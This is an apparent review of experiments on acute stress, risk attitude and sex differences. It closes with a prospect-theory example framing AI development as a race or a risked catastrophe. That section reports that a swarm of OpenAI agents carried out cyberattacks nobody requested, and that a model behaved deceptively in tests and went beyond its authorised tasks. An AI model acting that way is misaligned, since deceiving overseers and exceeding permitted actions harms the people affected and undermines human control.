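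Sokol-Hessner and colleagues tried to measure risk attitude, loss aversion and choice consistency separately. Their 120 participants, 64 of them women, came to the laboratory twice, about five days apart on average. Each time, they put an arm in ice-cold or lukewarm water and then made 150 choices for real money. A quarter had cold water on both days, a quarter on neither, a quarter only on the first and a quarter only on the second. The researchers could therefore separate the effect of stress from that of practice, which Porcelli and Delgado could not do.

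They described each person's choices with three numbers. As in prospect theory, a gain of x has the value x^ρ and a loss of x has the value −λ × x^ρ. The curvature ρ represents attitude to risk, and λ represents loss aversion. The third number, μ, represents consistency and determines how likely the person is to choose the gamble:

P(gamble) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−μ × (value of gamble − value of sure amount)))

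When the two options have the same value, a person chooses each with probability one half. When one is better, a person with a high μ nearly always chooses it, while a person with a μ near zero chooses almost at random.

The researchers could estimate risk attitude, loss aversion and consistency because they used two kinds of choice. The 30 gain-only choices mainly reflected risk attitude, while the 120 mixed gambles also reflected loss aversion. The consistency estimate depends on how often people chose differently from what their own preferences predicted.

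| Quantity | Without stress | With stress | 95% interval for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attitude to risk (ρ) | 0.92 | 0.92 | −5% to +6% |
| Loss aversion (λ) | 2.22 | 2.19 | −12% to +13% |
| Consistency (μ) | 25.9 | 25.8 | −15% to +17% |

The model measures changes on a logarithmic scale, and the percentages in the table are converted from that scale. The interval for loss aversion runs from −0.13 to 0.12 on the logarithmic scale. All three intervals are roughly centred on zero.

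With these estimates, a typical unstressed participant would accept a coin flip that could lose them $10 if it could also win them at least $23.80, compared with $23.40 for a stressed participant. Given the uncertainty about loss aversion, the true figure under stress could plausibly be between about $21 and $27.

Sokol-Hessner and colleagues also ran the analysis using each person's rise in cortisol instead of comparing cold and lukewarm water, and found no relationship with any of the three numbers. The 60 people who had cold water on only one of the two days gambled about equally often on each (p = 0.80).

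Repeating the task did change people's choices. On the second day, loss aversion rose from 2.22 to 2.57 and consistency from 25.9 to 34.3, so the method could detect changes of that size. If everyone had put an arm in cold water on the second day only, the researchers might have concluded that stress makes people more loss averse and more careful.

### Counting the errors

Parslow and Rose registered their hypotheses and analyses before running their experiment, which makes it harder to search the data afterwards for a comparison that happens to be significant. They expected stress to make people bolder and more prone to errors, and expected the extra errors to come from people with lower reasoning ability.

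Half of their 194 participants, students in Amsterdam, went through the group version of the Trier Social Stress Test. About 35 minutes after it began, they made the 20 choices between coin tosses. The choices appeared one per screen in random order, and the researchers paid out one of them.

Stressed participants chose the safer toss 13.16 times on average, compared with 12.67 times in the control group (p = 0.30). The researchers also put each person's choices back in order and counted reverse switches, the returns to the safer toss that reveal a mistake. Stressed participants averaged 1.63 of these and the control group 1.99 (p = 0.22). Stress did not make people noticeably bolder or more careless, and both small differences were in the opposite direction from what the researchers predicted.

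A reverse switch can arise because a person clicks on the wrong toss, which can happen anywhere in the list, or because she misjudges two tosses that she likes about equally, which happens mostly near the point where she switches. Parslow and Rose estimated attitude to risk assuming each kind of error in turn. Both times, stressed participants were slightly more risk averse, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.38 and p = 0.36).

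Reasoning ability mattered more than stress for the number of reverse switches. Each additional correct answer on a four-question reasoning test was associated with about 0.35 fewer reverse switches, and stress did not change this relationship.

Parslow and Rose also calculated Bayes factors. Their data on safe choices were 3.9 times more likely if stress has no effect than if it has an effect in either direction, and 12.2 times more likely than if it makes people take more risks. For reverse switches, the data were 3.1 times more likely with no effect than with a change in either direction, and 13.5 times more likely than with an increase.

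These Bayes factors depend on how large an effect the researchers allow for. Parslow and Rose used a standard setting that gives a 50% probability to effects larger than 0.7 standard deviations. Few people who believe stress affects risk taking would now expect an effect that large. The Bayes factors are therefore good evidence against a large effect but much weaker evidence against a small one.

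An experiment in Tokyo produced similar results with different measures. In *Acute stress does not affect economic behavior in the experimental laboratory*, Veszteg, Yamakawa and colleagues (2021) put 99 students through the group Trier test while 93 others read quietly. Both groups then chose three times between a lottery and a sure payment. They also decided how many of 100 boxes to open, earning one yen per box, or nothing if they opened the one that contained a "bomb". They also rated their willingness to take risks.

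Stressed students chose the lottery 1.22 times out of three, compared with 1.47 times in the control group (p = 0.085), but they opened 42 boxes, compared with 38 (p = 0.42). They also rated themselves as slightly less willing to take risks. None of these differences was significant. Stressed students took less risk in one of the tasks with money at stake and more in the other, which is easier to explain by chance than by a general change in attitude to risk. The only significant change was in men's lottery choices, after the researchers controlled for many other characteristics.

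Brocas, Carrillo and Kendall (2017), in *Stress Induces Contextual Blindness in Lotteries and Coordination Games*, asked participants to divide an amount between a safe and a risky option. Stressed participants put 64% in the safe option and unstressed participants 63%. The meta-analysis *No effects of acute stress on monetary delay discounting* also found no significant average effect of stress on whether people preferred a smaller payment now to a larger one later, though the results it pooled varied widely.

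### Sixteen earlier experiments

Parslow and Rose compared their results with those of 16 earlier experiments that used similar stressors or tasks. In eight of them, stress increased risk taking in at least one group of people or kind of choice, and in six it reduced risk taking. Three experiments found changes in both directions and are included in both counts. Fifteen had at least one comparison in which stress made no significant difference. Parslow and Rose see no clear direction in these results and think small samples are a very likely reason for the reported effects.

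The figure of 15 overstates the evidence that stress has no effect, because it includes experiments that found an effect in men but not in women, or over gains but not over losses. Small experiments also often miss real effects, so their failure to find one is weak evidence that there is none.

The other two counts total 11 of the 16 experiments, all of which found some effect, and this is a problem for the view that stress has none. If stress never changed risk taking and each experiment made four independent comparisons, about 19% of the experiments, or three of the 16, would find at least one significant difference by chance. For chance to produce 11, researchers would have had to make many more comparisons per experiment or leave many experiments with no significant results unpublished.

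The second possibility, publication bias, could explain why effects appear in both directions, since editors who prefer significant results may accept findings of more caution as readily as findings of more boldness. Sokol-Hessner and colleagues found that earlier experiments averaged about 60 participants, few enough for chance to produce large differences.

But neither they nor Parslow and Rose formally tested for publication bias. The 16 experiments also don't show its usual pattern, in which effects appear mainly in small samples. Bendahan and colleagues ran the largest experiment, with 352 participants, and found more risk taking right after the stressor, while one of the five experiments that found no effect had only 33 participants. Publication bias is still plausible, but its size is unknown, and some of the 11 effects may be real but limited to certain people or moments.

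### Does stress make people less consistent?

Chance is a better explanation for the earlier results than participants' mistakes, because the experiments that measured how consistently people chose found no decline under stress. Parslow and Rose's participants made slightly fewer errors when stressed, and consistency in Sokol-Hessner's experiment barely changed.

The drug experiment mentioned earlier, in which people divided money between themselves and others, also showed no loss of consistency. In *No effect of glucocorticoid and noradrenergic activity on consistency in prosocial choice*, Lüpken, Schnitzler and Kalenscher (2025) found none even when they compared choices made before the pills with choices made up to three hours afterwards. They cite earlier experiments in which people remained largely consistent under acute stress, after drinking alcohol or after too little sleep.

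Parslow and Rose reply that they chose an easy task, with the same even odds throughout, to keep errors low. Many earlier experiments used harder tasks, with odds and amounts that changed from choice to choice. Stress might cause mistakes only when people have a lot to work out.

This would fit the suggestion that poorer calculation explains Starcke and Brand's results, but Parslow and Rose have no direct evidence that errors explain the earlier results. Only two of the 16 experiments considered errors, Sokol-Hessner's and one that excluded people who had switched more than once. To test the explanation, researchers could give stressed and unstressed people easy and difficult versions of the same lotteries and compare their errors.

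### How small an effect could they have missed?

Parslow and Rose had a 90% chance of detecting an effect of 0.47 standard deviations. Starcke and Brand found an average effect of only 0.19 for stressors such as a speech. An experiment with 194 people would detect an effect of that size only about a quarter of the time, and a 90% chance of detecting it would require almost 1,200. Veszteg and colleagues similarly calculate that they had an 89% chance of detecting an effect of 0.5 standard deviations but only a 25% chance of detecting one of 0.2.

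Parslow and Rose's stressed participants were 0.15 standard deviations more cautious than the others. The 95% interval, calculated from their averages, runs from 0.13 towards boldness to 0.43 towards caution. It narrowly excludes an increase in risk taking of 0.19 but includes a moderate increase in caution. The experiment is therefore better evidence against the view that stress makes people bolder than against the view that it makes them more cautious.

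It doesn't conflict with the meta-analysis as a whole, either. Starcke and Brand found that stress had almost no effect in tasks where risky choices paid at least as much on average as safe ones, and in Parslow and Rose's task the riskier toss was usually the better one.

Sokol-Hessner's estimate of attitude to risk is more precise in money than in standard deviations. An even chance of winning $20 was worth about $9.40 to a typical participant without stress, and plausibly between $9.10 and $9.80 with it. But participants differed little in attitude to risk, so even these small changes amount to about 0.2 standard deviations towards caution or 0.25 towards boldness. An effect as large as the meta-analysis average is therefore possible, though it would change the value of this gamble by less than 50 cents.

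Critics can also question how stressed the participants were. Only 53% of Parslow and Rose's stressed group were cortisol responders, compared with 70% to 80% in most experiments with the Trier test. If stress affects choices only through cortisol, the non-responders would have diluted the effect, and a change of 0.4 standard deviations among responders would average about 0.2 standard deviations across the whole group.

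Parslow and Rose therefore compared the 49 stressed responders with 92 members of the control group. The responders made 12.67 safe choices on average and the control group 12.64 (p = 0.96). This partly answers the objection, but the comparison is less precise and no longer randomized. The responders had also scored higher on a reasoning test taken before the stressor (2.67 correct answers compared with 2.14, p = 0.02), so the stressor cannot explain this difference.

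This criticism applies less to the experiment by Veszteg and colleagues. Although they set a higher threshold for a cortisol response, 75% of the stressed students met it, and those students did not differ significantly from the others on any of the three risk measures.

### Losses, long odds and the first few minutes

None of these experiments tested whether stress makes people take more risks when they can only lose. Parslow and Rose's coin tosses always paid something, and Veszteg and colleagues also offered only gains. In Sokol-Hessner's experiment, people could always avoid a possible loss by choosing a guaranteed payoff of zero, so they never had to choose between a sure loss and a gamble that might cost them more.

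Sokol-Hessner and colleagues used a model with a single curvature, ρ, for gains and losses, in which a person who becomes more cautious over gains also becomes bolder over losses. Porcelli and Delgado's view predicts this combination. The stable value of ρ does not fully refute their view, because only the prediction about gains was tested directly. If stress changed only people's attitude to losses, the model would have no separate parameter for that change and might partly record it as a change in loss aversion.

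Sokol-Hessner and colleagues, like Parslow and Rose, used only sure amounts and even odds to keep probability weighting from affecting the results. They therefore could not have detected whether stress changed how much weight people give to a 1% chance. Kandasamy and colleagues found a change of this kind in men after a week of raised cortisol, so it is worth testing under acute stress too.

Timing also limits what the null results can rule out. Participants started choosing roughly 15 minutes after the cold water in Sokol-Hessner's experiment and half an hour or more after the start of the Trier test in the other two. The results are therefore compatible with both the early boldness that Bendahan and colleagues found and the early caution that Mulay and colleagues found. They mainly show that risk preferences are stable once the fast stress response has faded.

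### Opposite effects that cancel out

Parslow and Rose acknowledge that stress may have made some participants bolder and others more cautious, so that the changes cancelled out in the average. They could not check this because each person chose only once, either with or without stress.

von Helversen and Rieskamp (2020), in *Stress‐related changes in financial risk taking*, suggest that mood may determine the direction. They gave 70 people a financial risk task and put half of them through the cold pressor test. The cold water raised cortisol, blood pressure and the feeling of arousal, but did not directly change people's choices or make their mood worse on average. Among the stressed participants, however, those in a worse mood took more risks. In the control group, mood made no such difference. The researchers found the same pattern when they divided people by cortisol instead: a bad mood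 went with more risk taking only in those whose cortisol had risen strongly.

If this is right, cortisol matters only in combination with mood, so researchers who measure only cortisol could easily miss an effect of stress. This might also help explain why experiments disagree, since a humiliating interview and cold water probably affect mood differently.

The evidence is thin, though. von Helversen and Rieskamp call their study exploratory, and with about 35 people in each group, it is hard to estimate a difference in how strongly mood predicts choices. They also did not control participants' moods, so people who felt bad may have differed in other ways, such as how anxious they usually are. In a 2013 conference paper, the same researchers divided the results differently and, according to Sokol-Hessner and colleagues, reported more gambling under stress for some amounts of money and less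 for others. To test the role of mood, researchers could randomly assign people to a sad or neutral film and to cold or lukewarm water, and decide in advance which comparison counts.

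## Whether stress affects men and women differently

If stress made men take more risks and women take fewer, an experiment that averaged over both might find no change. Several researchers think this happens, and it could explain some of the null results. An experiment's outcome would then also depend on the ratio of men to women taking part.

### A balloon game after cold water

*Acute Stress Increases Sex Differences in Risk Seeking* (Lighthall, Mather and Gorlick, 2009) is the best-known evidence that stress affects men's and women's risk taking differently. The study included 23 women and 22 men. About half held a hand in ice water for three minutes, and the rest used room-temperature water. Fifteen minutes later, everyone played the balloon task with 30 balloons. Players saw a list of invented high scores to aim for but could not win any money.

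On balloons that did not burst, stressed men averaged 48 pumps, compared with 43 for unstressed men. Stressed women averaged 32, compared with 39 for unstressed women. These opposite effects cancelled out, so stress had no detectable effect on the sample as a whole (p = 0.76), but its effects on men and women differed significantly (p = 0.02, calculated from the reported statistics).

Lighthall and colleagues also describe the change in each sex as significant by itself, but a standard test based on their figures gives p-values of about 0.14 for men and 0.06 for women. The experiment is therefore evidence that stress affected the sexes differently, but it does not establish that stress made men bolder.

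A general decline in performance cannot explain the result. Average earnings in this game peak at 64 pumps, so the change in the number of pumps would have increased men's earnings and reduced women's.

Cortisol does not explain the men's behaviour either, because it hardly rose in stressed men. It rose sharply in stressed women, and women with larger rises pumped less (r = −0.43). That correlation includes the unstressed women, so it may partly reflect the difference between stressed and unstressed women. The effect of stress still differed between the sexes when the researchers left out the two stressed women with the largest cortisol rises and the two stressed men with the smallest.

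Lighthall and colleagues suggest an evolutionary explanation based on the "tend-and-befriend" theory of psychologist Shelley Taylor and her colleagues. A mother who fought a predator or ran from it would have left her children unprotected, so evolution may have favoured a calmer response to danger in women. Men may have gained more from fighting over territory or resources. The theory concerns physical danger and care for children, so applying it to pumping a balloon on a screen is a large extrapolation. Lighthall and colleagues also mention oxytocin and testosterone as possible causes but measured neither.

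Later balloon experiments had mixed results. According to Molins and colleagues, one again found that stress made men bolder and women more cautious, while another found more caution in both sexes. Lighthall's own later balloon experiment found no difference in risk taking between stressed and unstressed people. Molins and colleagues themselves found a lower preference for risk, which fits the claim about women, but they had only 16 men, too few to show whether men react differently.

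### Cortisol and the card decks

*Stress and decision-making in humans* (van den Bos, Harteveld and Stoop, 2009) reports that the difference between men and women depends on how much cortisol rises. Men and women took the Trier Social Stress Test and then played the Iowa Gambling Task. The more a man's cortisol had risen, the worse he played. Women played better after a slight rise and worse after a large one.

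This supports only part of the claim, because women with a large cortisol response played worse, as men did. Poor play may also reflect slow learning, and people with large and small cortisol responses may have differed in other ways.

Lighthall and colleagues mention an earlier experiment by Preston and colleagues, with the same task, in which stressed women chose better decks and stressed men chose worse ones. Later papers cite the experiment as support for the claim, but Lighthall and colleagues describe the result as a non-significant trend.

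van den Bos, Taris and colleagues (2014), in *Salivary cortisol and alpha-amylase levels during an assessment procedure*, looked for the same relationship outside the laboratory. They tested 49 men and 34 women who were applying for a master's course at the Dutch police academy, during an assessment that candidates generally find stressful. The applicants guessed whether a token was under a red or a blue box and bet some of their points on the guess. They could see how many boxes there were of each colour, so they knew the odds.

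Men with more cortisol in their saliva bet a larger share of their points after choosing the more likely colour (r = 0.41). In women the correlation was weakly negative and not significant (r = −0.24), and the difference between the two correlations was significant (p = 0.004). The men's correlation fell to between 0.33 and 0.36 when the researchers adjusted for time of day.

The fast stress system showed the opposite pattern. Women with more alpha-amylase, the salivary marker of noradrenaline, took more risk, while men with more of it took slightly less. Stress raises both cortisol and alpha-amylase, so these correlations do not imply that it makes women cautious overall. The study also had no unstressed group, and ambitious or competitive men may simply have had higher cortisol and placed larger bets. On average, men bet 53% of their points and women 54%. If the assessment had made men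 take more risk and women take less, their bets should have differed more, unless the women had been much bolder to begin with.

### Men who became more cautious

The claim that stress affects men and women differently has more support in pooled data than in some of the larger single experiments. According to *Risky Decision Making Under Stressful Conditions*, Starcke and Brand's meta-analysis found no significant difference between the sexes overall, but the difference came close to significance for stressors such as a speech (p = 0.051), with men taking more risks and women fewer. This result is weak support for the claim and does not refute it.

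Parslow and Rose list a larger experiment whose results fit the claim. Among 208 people, stress made men more willing to speculate and women less willing. Participants decided whether to buy an asset at various prices, and the higher the price, the less likely they were to be able to resell it. Such choices also depend on what people expect others to do, so stress could have changed men's expectations about other buyers instead of their attitude to risk.

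By contrast, Bendahan and colleagues studied 352 people and found no difference between men and women in how stress affected risk taking. Cahlíková and Cingl (2016), in *Risk preferences under acute stress*, even found that stress made men more cautious. They used the group version of the Trier test to cause stress and a price list to measure the cash value each person gave to gambles. Parslow and Rose report that this study had 146 participants.

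Stress reduced that cash value among men by 69% of the difference between unstressed men and unstressed women. This figure compares all men assigned to the stressor with all men in the control group. For men who became stressed because of the stressor, the researchers estimate 89%. If the unstressed women were more cautious than the unstressed men, as is usually found, stress moved men most of the way towards them. Women also became more cautious, but the change was smaller and not significant.

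This finding is hard to reconcile with the balloon experiment, in which stress widened the difference between the sexes. It also has weaknesses. The effect in men appeared after the researchers controlled for personal characteristics, and their main analysis excluded people who switched back and forth in the price list. Parslow and Rose point out that Cahlíková and Cingl did not check whether stress affected the number of such errors.

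In an unplanned analysis of their own data, Parslow and Rose looked at men and women separately. Stressed women made more safe choices than unstressed women (p = 0.038), while stressed and unstressed men chose almost identically (p = 0.941). Women did not make more errors under stress, so errors do not seem to explain their safer choices.

The evidence for an effect in women is slight, with a Bayes factor of 1.1, so the data fit "no effect" and "some effect" about equally well. For men, the data were 4.9 times more likely if stress had no effect. Parslow and Rose did not test whether the effect differed between the sexes. A test based on their estimates of risk attitude would give a p-value of about 0.2, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

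In *Risky Decision Making Under Stressful Conditions*, Starcke and colleagues report the opposite result. Participants managed a simulated waste-water plant and could choose between safe options and riskier ones with higher rewards. The Trier test made women take more risks but had no such effect on men.

### Small and large cortisol responses

*Risky Decision Making Under Stressful Conditions*, by Dreyer and colleagues, also describes an experiment with 40 men and 40 women. Half the men and half the women gave a speech about their own death to two judges, counted backwards from 2,043 in steps of 17 and put an arm in cold water. All the participants then spent time in an online chatroom and played the Iowa Gambling Task. The other people in the chatroom worked for the researchers, and one suggested meeting in person.

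The relationship between cortisol and risk did not differ detectably between men and women in either the card game or the chatroom, although women were less willing than men to meet a stranger from the chatroom. In the card game, people with a large cortisol response chose safer decks than both the unstressed group and people with a small response. In the chatroom, people with a small response were more willing to meet a stranger, and their odds of giving a riskier answer were 3.6 times those of the unstressed group (plausible range 1.3 to 10.7).

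These results suggest that the size of the cortisol response matters more than sex, but the researchers split each sex into high and low responders at its own midpoint. A man counted as a high responder if his cortisol rose by more than about 4.9 nanomoles per litre, while a woman needed a rise of only 1.7. Men and women who ranked similarly within their own sex may therefore have behaved alike, but they did so at different levels of cortisol.

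The card result is also less certain than it looks. The statistics imply that the researchers analyzed each person's five blocks of 20 cards as if they came from five different people. This makes the sample seem five times larger than it was, so a chance difference between the groups can look reliable.

Dreyer and colleagues suggest that the men in their study made safer choices than the men in van den Bos's because their cortisol rose more, by about 12 nanomoles per litre compared with 8.5 among van den Bos's high responders. If so, rising cortisol would make men take more risks up to a point and fewer beyond it, the reverse of what van den Bos and colleagues found in women. Researchers would have to test this in a new sample.

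### Several changes at once

Stress could change several parts of a decision, so a single measure of risk taking may hide differences between the sexes. Gray, Malone and Shields (2025), in *Acute stress differentially influences risky decision-making processes by sex*, randomly assigned 147 people to a stressor or a control condition and estimated the quantities used in prospect theory. Overall, stress increased risk taking. The table compares stressed women and men with unstressed people of the same sex.

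| Part of the decision | Stressed women | Stressed men |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude to risk over gains | Risk seeking | No change described |
| Loss aversion | Slightly lower | Very low |
| Probability weighting | Accurate | Less accurate |
| Choice consistency | Lower | No change described |

If these results are right, which sex seems bolder under stress depends largely on the gambles used. In mixed gambles, where people can gain or lose, men would change a lot because of their very low loss aversion, and women would change only a little. Loss aversion has no effect when people can only gain, and women would then show the clearer change.

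The odds also matter because people usually give small probabilities too much weight and large ones too little. A woman who weighed probabilities more accurately under stress would find a long shot less attractive and a likely win more so. A man whose weighting became more distorted would be drawn more to the long shot. Kandasamy and colleagues found greater distortion in men, but not in women, after a week on hydrocortisone.

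The results contradict the simple claim about women, since stressed women became risk seeking over gains. They also conflict with Parslow and Rose's experiment, in which people could only gain and all the odds were even. Those conditions should have made this risk seeking easy to see, but stressed women were slightly more cautious than unstressed women and made no more errors.

There are several reasons to be cautious about the experiment's results. Each of the four groups had only about 37 people, and comparing four quantities in each sex meant eight comparisons, any of which could show a difference by chance. Less consistent choices also make the other quantities harder to estimate, so some of what the statistical model measured as women's taste for risk may have been errors in their choices.

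The University of Arkansas' *People Make Riskier Choices When Stressed, and Here's Why* mentions that the money was also hypothetical. The same article claims that stressed women are better at predicting the outcome of a decision and that stressed men better understand its consequences. Gray and colleagues report more narrowly that women judged the given probabilities more accurately and that men had low loss aversion. These findings do not show that women could predict which gamble would win or that men better understood the consequences.

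### Does it matter whether people know they are under stress?

People may behave as they think a man or a woman should under pressure. Pighin, Fornasiero and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Stress awareness and decision-making under uncertainty* with a stressor that people seldom notice. Their 64 participants played the Iowa Gambling Task in a sealed chamber, once in normal air and once in air with as little oxygen as at an altitude of 3,000 metres. The researchers told 34 of them which air they were breathing and asked the other 30 to guess. Those 30 guessed no better than chance, although their heart rates and blood oxygen changed as the informed group's did.

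Men who knew about the low oxygen chose the bad decks more often than they did in normal air (p = 0.042). Women who knew chose them slightly less often, and men and women who did not know chose them slightly more often, but these changes were not significant. The combined effect of oxygen, knowledge and sex was significant (p = 0.010).

Pighin and colleagues conclude that the difference between the sexes comes from how people interpret stress. Beliefs about gender might contribute. Among informed men, those who more strongly believed that men take more risks than women chose more bad decks. But the correlation was about as strong in normal air (r = 0.50) as in low oxygen (r = 0.53), so it is weak evidence about how men react to stress.

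Some other results do not fit their conclusion. In the last 40 cards, after players had time to learn about the decks, men chose bad decks more often than women did when oxygen was low, whether or not they knew it was low. The combined effect of oxygen, knowledge and sex was no longer significant (p = 0.776), perhaps because there were fewer choices to analyze.

The p-values may also make the evidence look stronger than it is. The model allowed people to differ in how often they chose bad decks, but not in how strongly low oxygen affected them. If this effect varied between people, as seems likely, the model overstates how precisely the average effect can be estimated from 64 people. Together, the factors in the model explained only 0.6% of the variation in choices. The researchers did not measure cortisol, so their results may not apply to the slow stress response.

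The idea is still worth testing with ordinary stressors. People who give a speech to a panel know that it is stressful, so the Trier test cannot separate their bodily response from what they think about it.

### Why men and women are hard to compare

The same stressor may not affect men and women equally, so a difference in their choices need not mean that they react differently to the same amount of stress. In Lighthall's study, ice water raised cortisol more in women than in men, while Dreyer's combined stressor raised it more in men. *No effects of acute stress on monetary delay discounting* mentions evidence that men have the larger cortisol response to the Trier test while women report feeling more stressed. Matching men and women on cortisol may therefore leave them feeling unequally stressed, and matching them on how stressed they feel may leave their cortisol unequal.

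The menstrual cycle and hormonal contraception can also affect cortisol. Dreyer and colleagues excluded women who took oral contraceptives and tested the others only in the luteal phase, the roughly 12 days before a period, when women's resting cortisol resembles men's. None of the women in Lighthall's experiment used hormonal contraception. In Parslow and Rose's sample, 28% did, although they found no sign that oral contraceptives affected the cortisol response. Van den Bos, Taris and colleagues did not account for either the cycle or contraception in their study of police applicants. Strict selection reduces the influence of these factors on the comparison, but the results then apply only to some women, for part of each month.

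The menstrual cycle might affect choices in other ways. The meta-analysis *The Iowa Gambling Task* cites evidence that women respond more strongly to the rewarding effects of amphetamine in the first half of the cycle, before ovulation. It also mentions that anxiety affects men's and women's performance in the card game differently. An apparent effect of sex could therefore partly reflect which women took part, when in their cycle they were tested and how anxious the participants usually were.

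Sample size is a more basic problem. Suppose stress makes men 0.2 standard deviations bolder and women 0.2 more cautious. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, researchers would need almost 800 people, divided equally between the sexes and between stress and control groups. If stress affected only men, by the same amount, researchers would need more than 3,000 people.

An experiment the size of Lighthall's would detect the first of these differences about one time in ten. The result would be significant only if the effects on men and women appeared to differ by at least 1.2 standard deviations, three times the true difference in this example. Small experiments that find a significant difference are therefore likely to exaggerate it. Nearly every researcher also records sex, so the sexes are easy to compare after the experiment. If researchers tend to report the comparison only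 when it is significant, the published results will make differences between the sexes look more common than they are.

### Averages and individuals

Stress may make men bolder and women more cautious on average, but this is unproven. The balloon and speculation experiments support the claim, and the pooled results for psychological stressors tend in the same direction. However, Cahlíková and Cingl found that stress made men more cautious, Gray and colleagues found that stressed women sought risk in gambles over gains, and the largest experiment found no difference between the sexes. In a convincing test, researchers would give several hundred men and women the same gambles, with gains, losses and mixed outcomes, and specify the comparison between the sexes in advance.

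In a USC news article, Lighthall suggested including both men and women in important decisions because they offer different perspectives. The evidence that stress affects men and women differently is too inconsistent to support this suggestion, though there may be other good reasons to follow it.

Even if a difference were confirmed, it would be little help in predicting how a particular person responds to stress. Suppose again that stress raises the average man's risk-taking by 0.2 standard deviations and lowers the average woman's by the same amount, and that men and women take equal risks on average when calm. A randomly chosen stressed man would then take more risk than a randomly chosen stressed woman only about 61% of the time.

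Measuring cortisol would not help much. Even among the police applicants, where the relationship in men was fairly strong, cortisol accounted for only about 17% of the variation in how much they bet.

Most of these experiments tested each person only once, so they also cannot show how individuals changed. A modest rise in men's average risk taking could mean that nearly all men became slightly bolder, or that some became much bolder while others became more cautious. Researchers would have to test each person many times, both with and without stress, to find out how that person reacts, because people's choices vary even when they are not stressed.

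## Go or wait, framed as a lost race or as a risked catastrophe

Experimenters usually set the reference point in laboratory studies. Outside the laboratory, people often choose their own, so two people who agree on the possible outcomes may disagree about which ones are losses.

Suppose a company has a small lead over a rival in developing a powerful technology that it doesn't fully understand. It can go ahead now and risk a catastrophe, or wait until the technology is safer and let the rival overtake it. In the race frame, a manager thinks "we hold the lead", so waiting is a sure loss and going ahead offers a chance of losing nothing. In the catastrophe frame, a manager thinks "we are safe so far" and doesn't count the lead as something the company already owns. Waiting then keeps what the company has, while going ahead risks it for a chance of winning the race.

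Suppose both managers think the lead is worth 30 units, and that a catastrophe would leave the company 600 units worse off than if it kept the lead safely.

| Outcome | Counted from "we hold the lead" | Counted from "we are safe so far" |
|---|---|---|
| Go ahead, and nothing goes wrong | 0 | +30 |
| Wait | −30 | 0 |
| Go ahead, and a catastrophe follows | −600 | −570 |

The two columns describe the same outcomes, with 30 units added in the right-hand one. If this difference alone changes the managers' choices, that is a framing effect in the strict sense.

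### Both frames in writing about advanced AI

Politicians and companies often describe AI development as a race. According to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), when Senator Ted Cruz announced a hearing on "Winning the AI Race", he argued that the United States should outrace China in innovation and not burden developers with European-style regulations. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* quotes the US government's AI Action Plan, which opens by claiming that the country is "in a race to achieve global dominance".

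The AI company Anthropic sets the reference point more explicitly in a text about the United States and China in 2028. It claims that democracies have a substantial lead in computing power and that their task is "largely to avoid squandering our advantage". Anything that helps China catch up is a loss relative to that lead.

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) warn in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* that both an actual race and talk of a race could encourage developers to cut corners. An actual race changes what happens to a company that waits, while talk of a race may change only how people see the same outcomes.

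In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argues for slowing down mainly in terms of catastrophe. He is concerned that AI systems increasingly help to build their successors and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents carried out cyberattacks nobody had asked for. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

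His argument depends on what developers would do with the extra time. He thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023, because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. Today's models are capable enough for that research, and he believes even an extra year or two of it could greatly reduce the risk.

But Amodei argues that a coordinated slowdown would preserve the United States' lead, and The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he wants to restrict China's access to advanced chips. In the example, this would reduce the 30-unit loss from waiting. However, a slowdown that preserved the US lead would require China to accept second place, and the Chinese newspaper Global Times saw the proposal as an attempt to hold China back, according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the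 Hardest Test*.

Both frames also appear in Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). He calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, but he still wants developers to slow down enough to proceed safely. He also objects to treating AI as a gamble with a fixed probability of disaster, because developers can change that probability. This is a fair objection to any simple choice between going and waiting, since a company that waits may face a smaller risk when it later goes ahead. Waiting would then be worth more than it is in the example.

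In September 2026, OpenAI chose to wait and shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model behaved more deceptively in tests than its predecessor and went beyond the tasks it was authorised to do. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off and said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, OpenAI had to choose between a more persistent model and one that avoided unsafe or unauthorised actions.

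Jain's explanation is about a safety standard rather than OpenAI's position in a race, so it is closer to the catastrophe frame. However, the company had already released GPT-6 Astra and may have lost little by holding back another model.

These texts show how people justify their decisions in public, but they do not show that the wording changed anyone's decision or that anyone was under acute stress when deciding.

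Some disagreements that sound like differences in framing are about how bad the outcomes are, and changing the reference point would not settle them. The investor Marc Andreessen, quoted in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, calls Chinese global dominance "the single greatest risk of AI". For someone who believes this, losing the race is itself the catastrophe, and waiting might mean a loss of hundreds of units instead of 30.

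### What a typical person would choose

The prospect theory formulas, with Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 parameters, predict how the frame would affect a typical person. Suppose first that going ahead carries a 5% chance of catastrophe. The average loss from going ahead is then 5% of 600, or 30, the same as the loss from waiting. A person who cared only about averages would be indifferent.

In the race frame, waiting is a sure loss of 30. Its value is −2.25 × 30^0.88, or −44.9. Going ahead carries a 5% chance of losing 600. That loss has a value of −626.6 and its chance has a weight of 0.111, so going ahead is worth −69.8 and the typical person waits.

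In the catastrophe frame, waiting is worth 0. Going ahead brings a 95% chance of gaining 30, which is worth 15.8, and a 5% chance of losing 570, which is worth −66.7. The total is −50.9, so the typical person waits in this frame too.

The result changes if the possible harm is smaller but much more likely. Suppose going ahead brings a 50% chance of losing 60, measured from the lead, so the average loss is still 30.

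| Risk of going ahead | Race frame: wait | Race frame: go | Catastrophe frame: wait | Catastrophe frame: go |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% chance of losing 600 | −44.9 | −69.8 | 0 | −50.9 |
| 50% chance of losing 60 | −44.9 | −37.5 | 0 | −12.0 |

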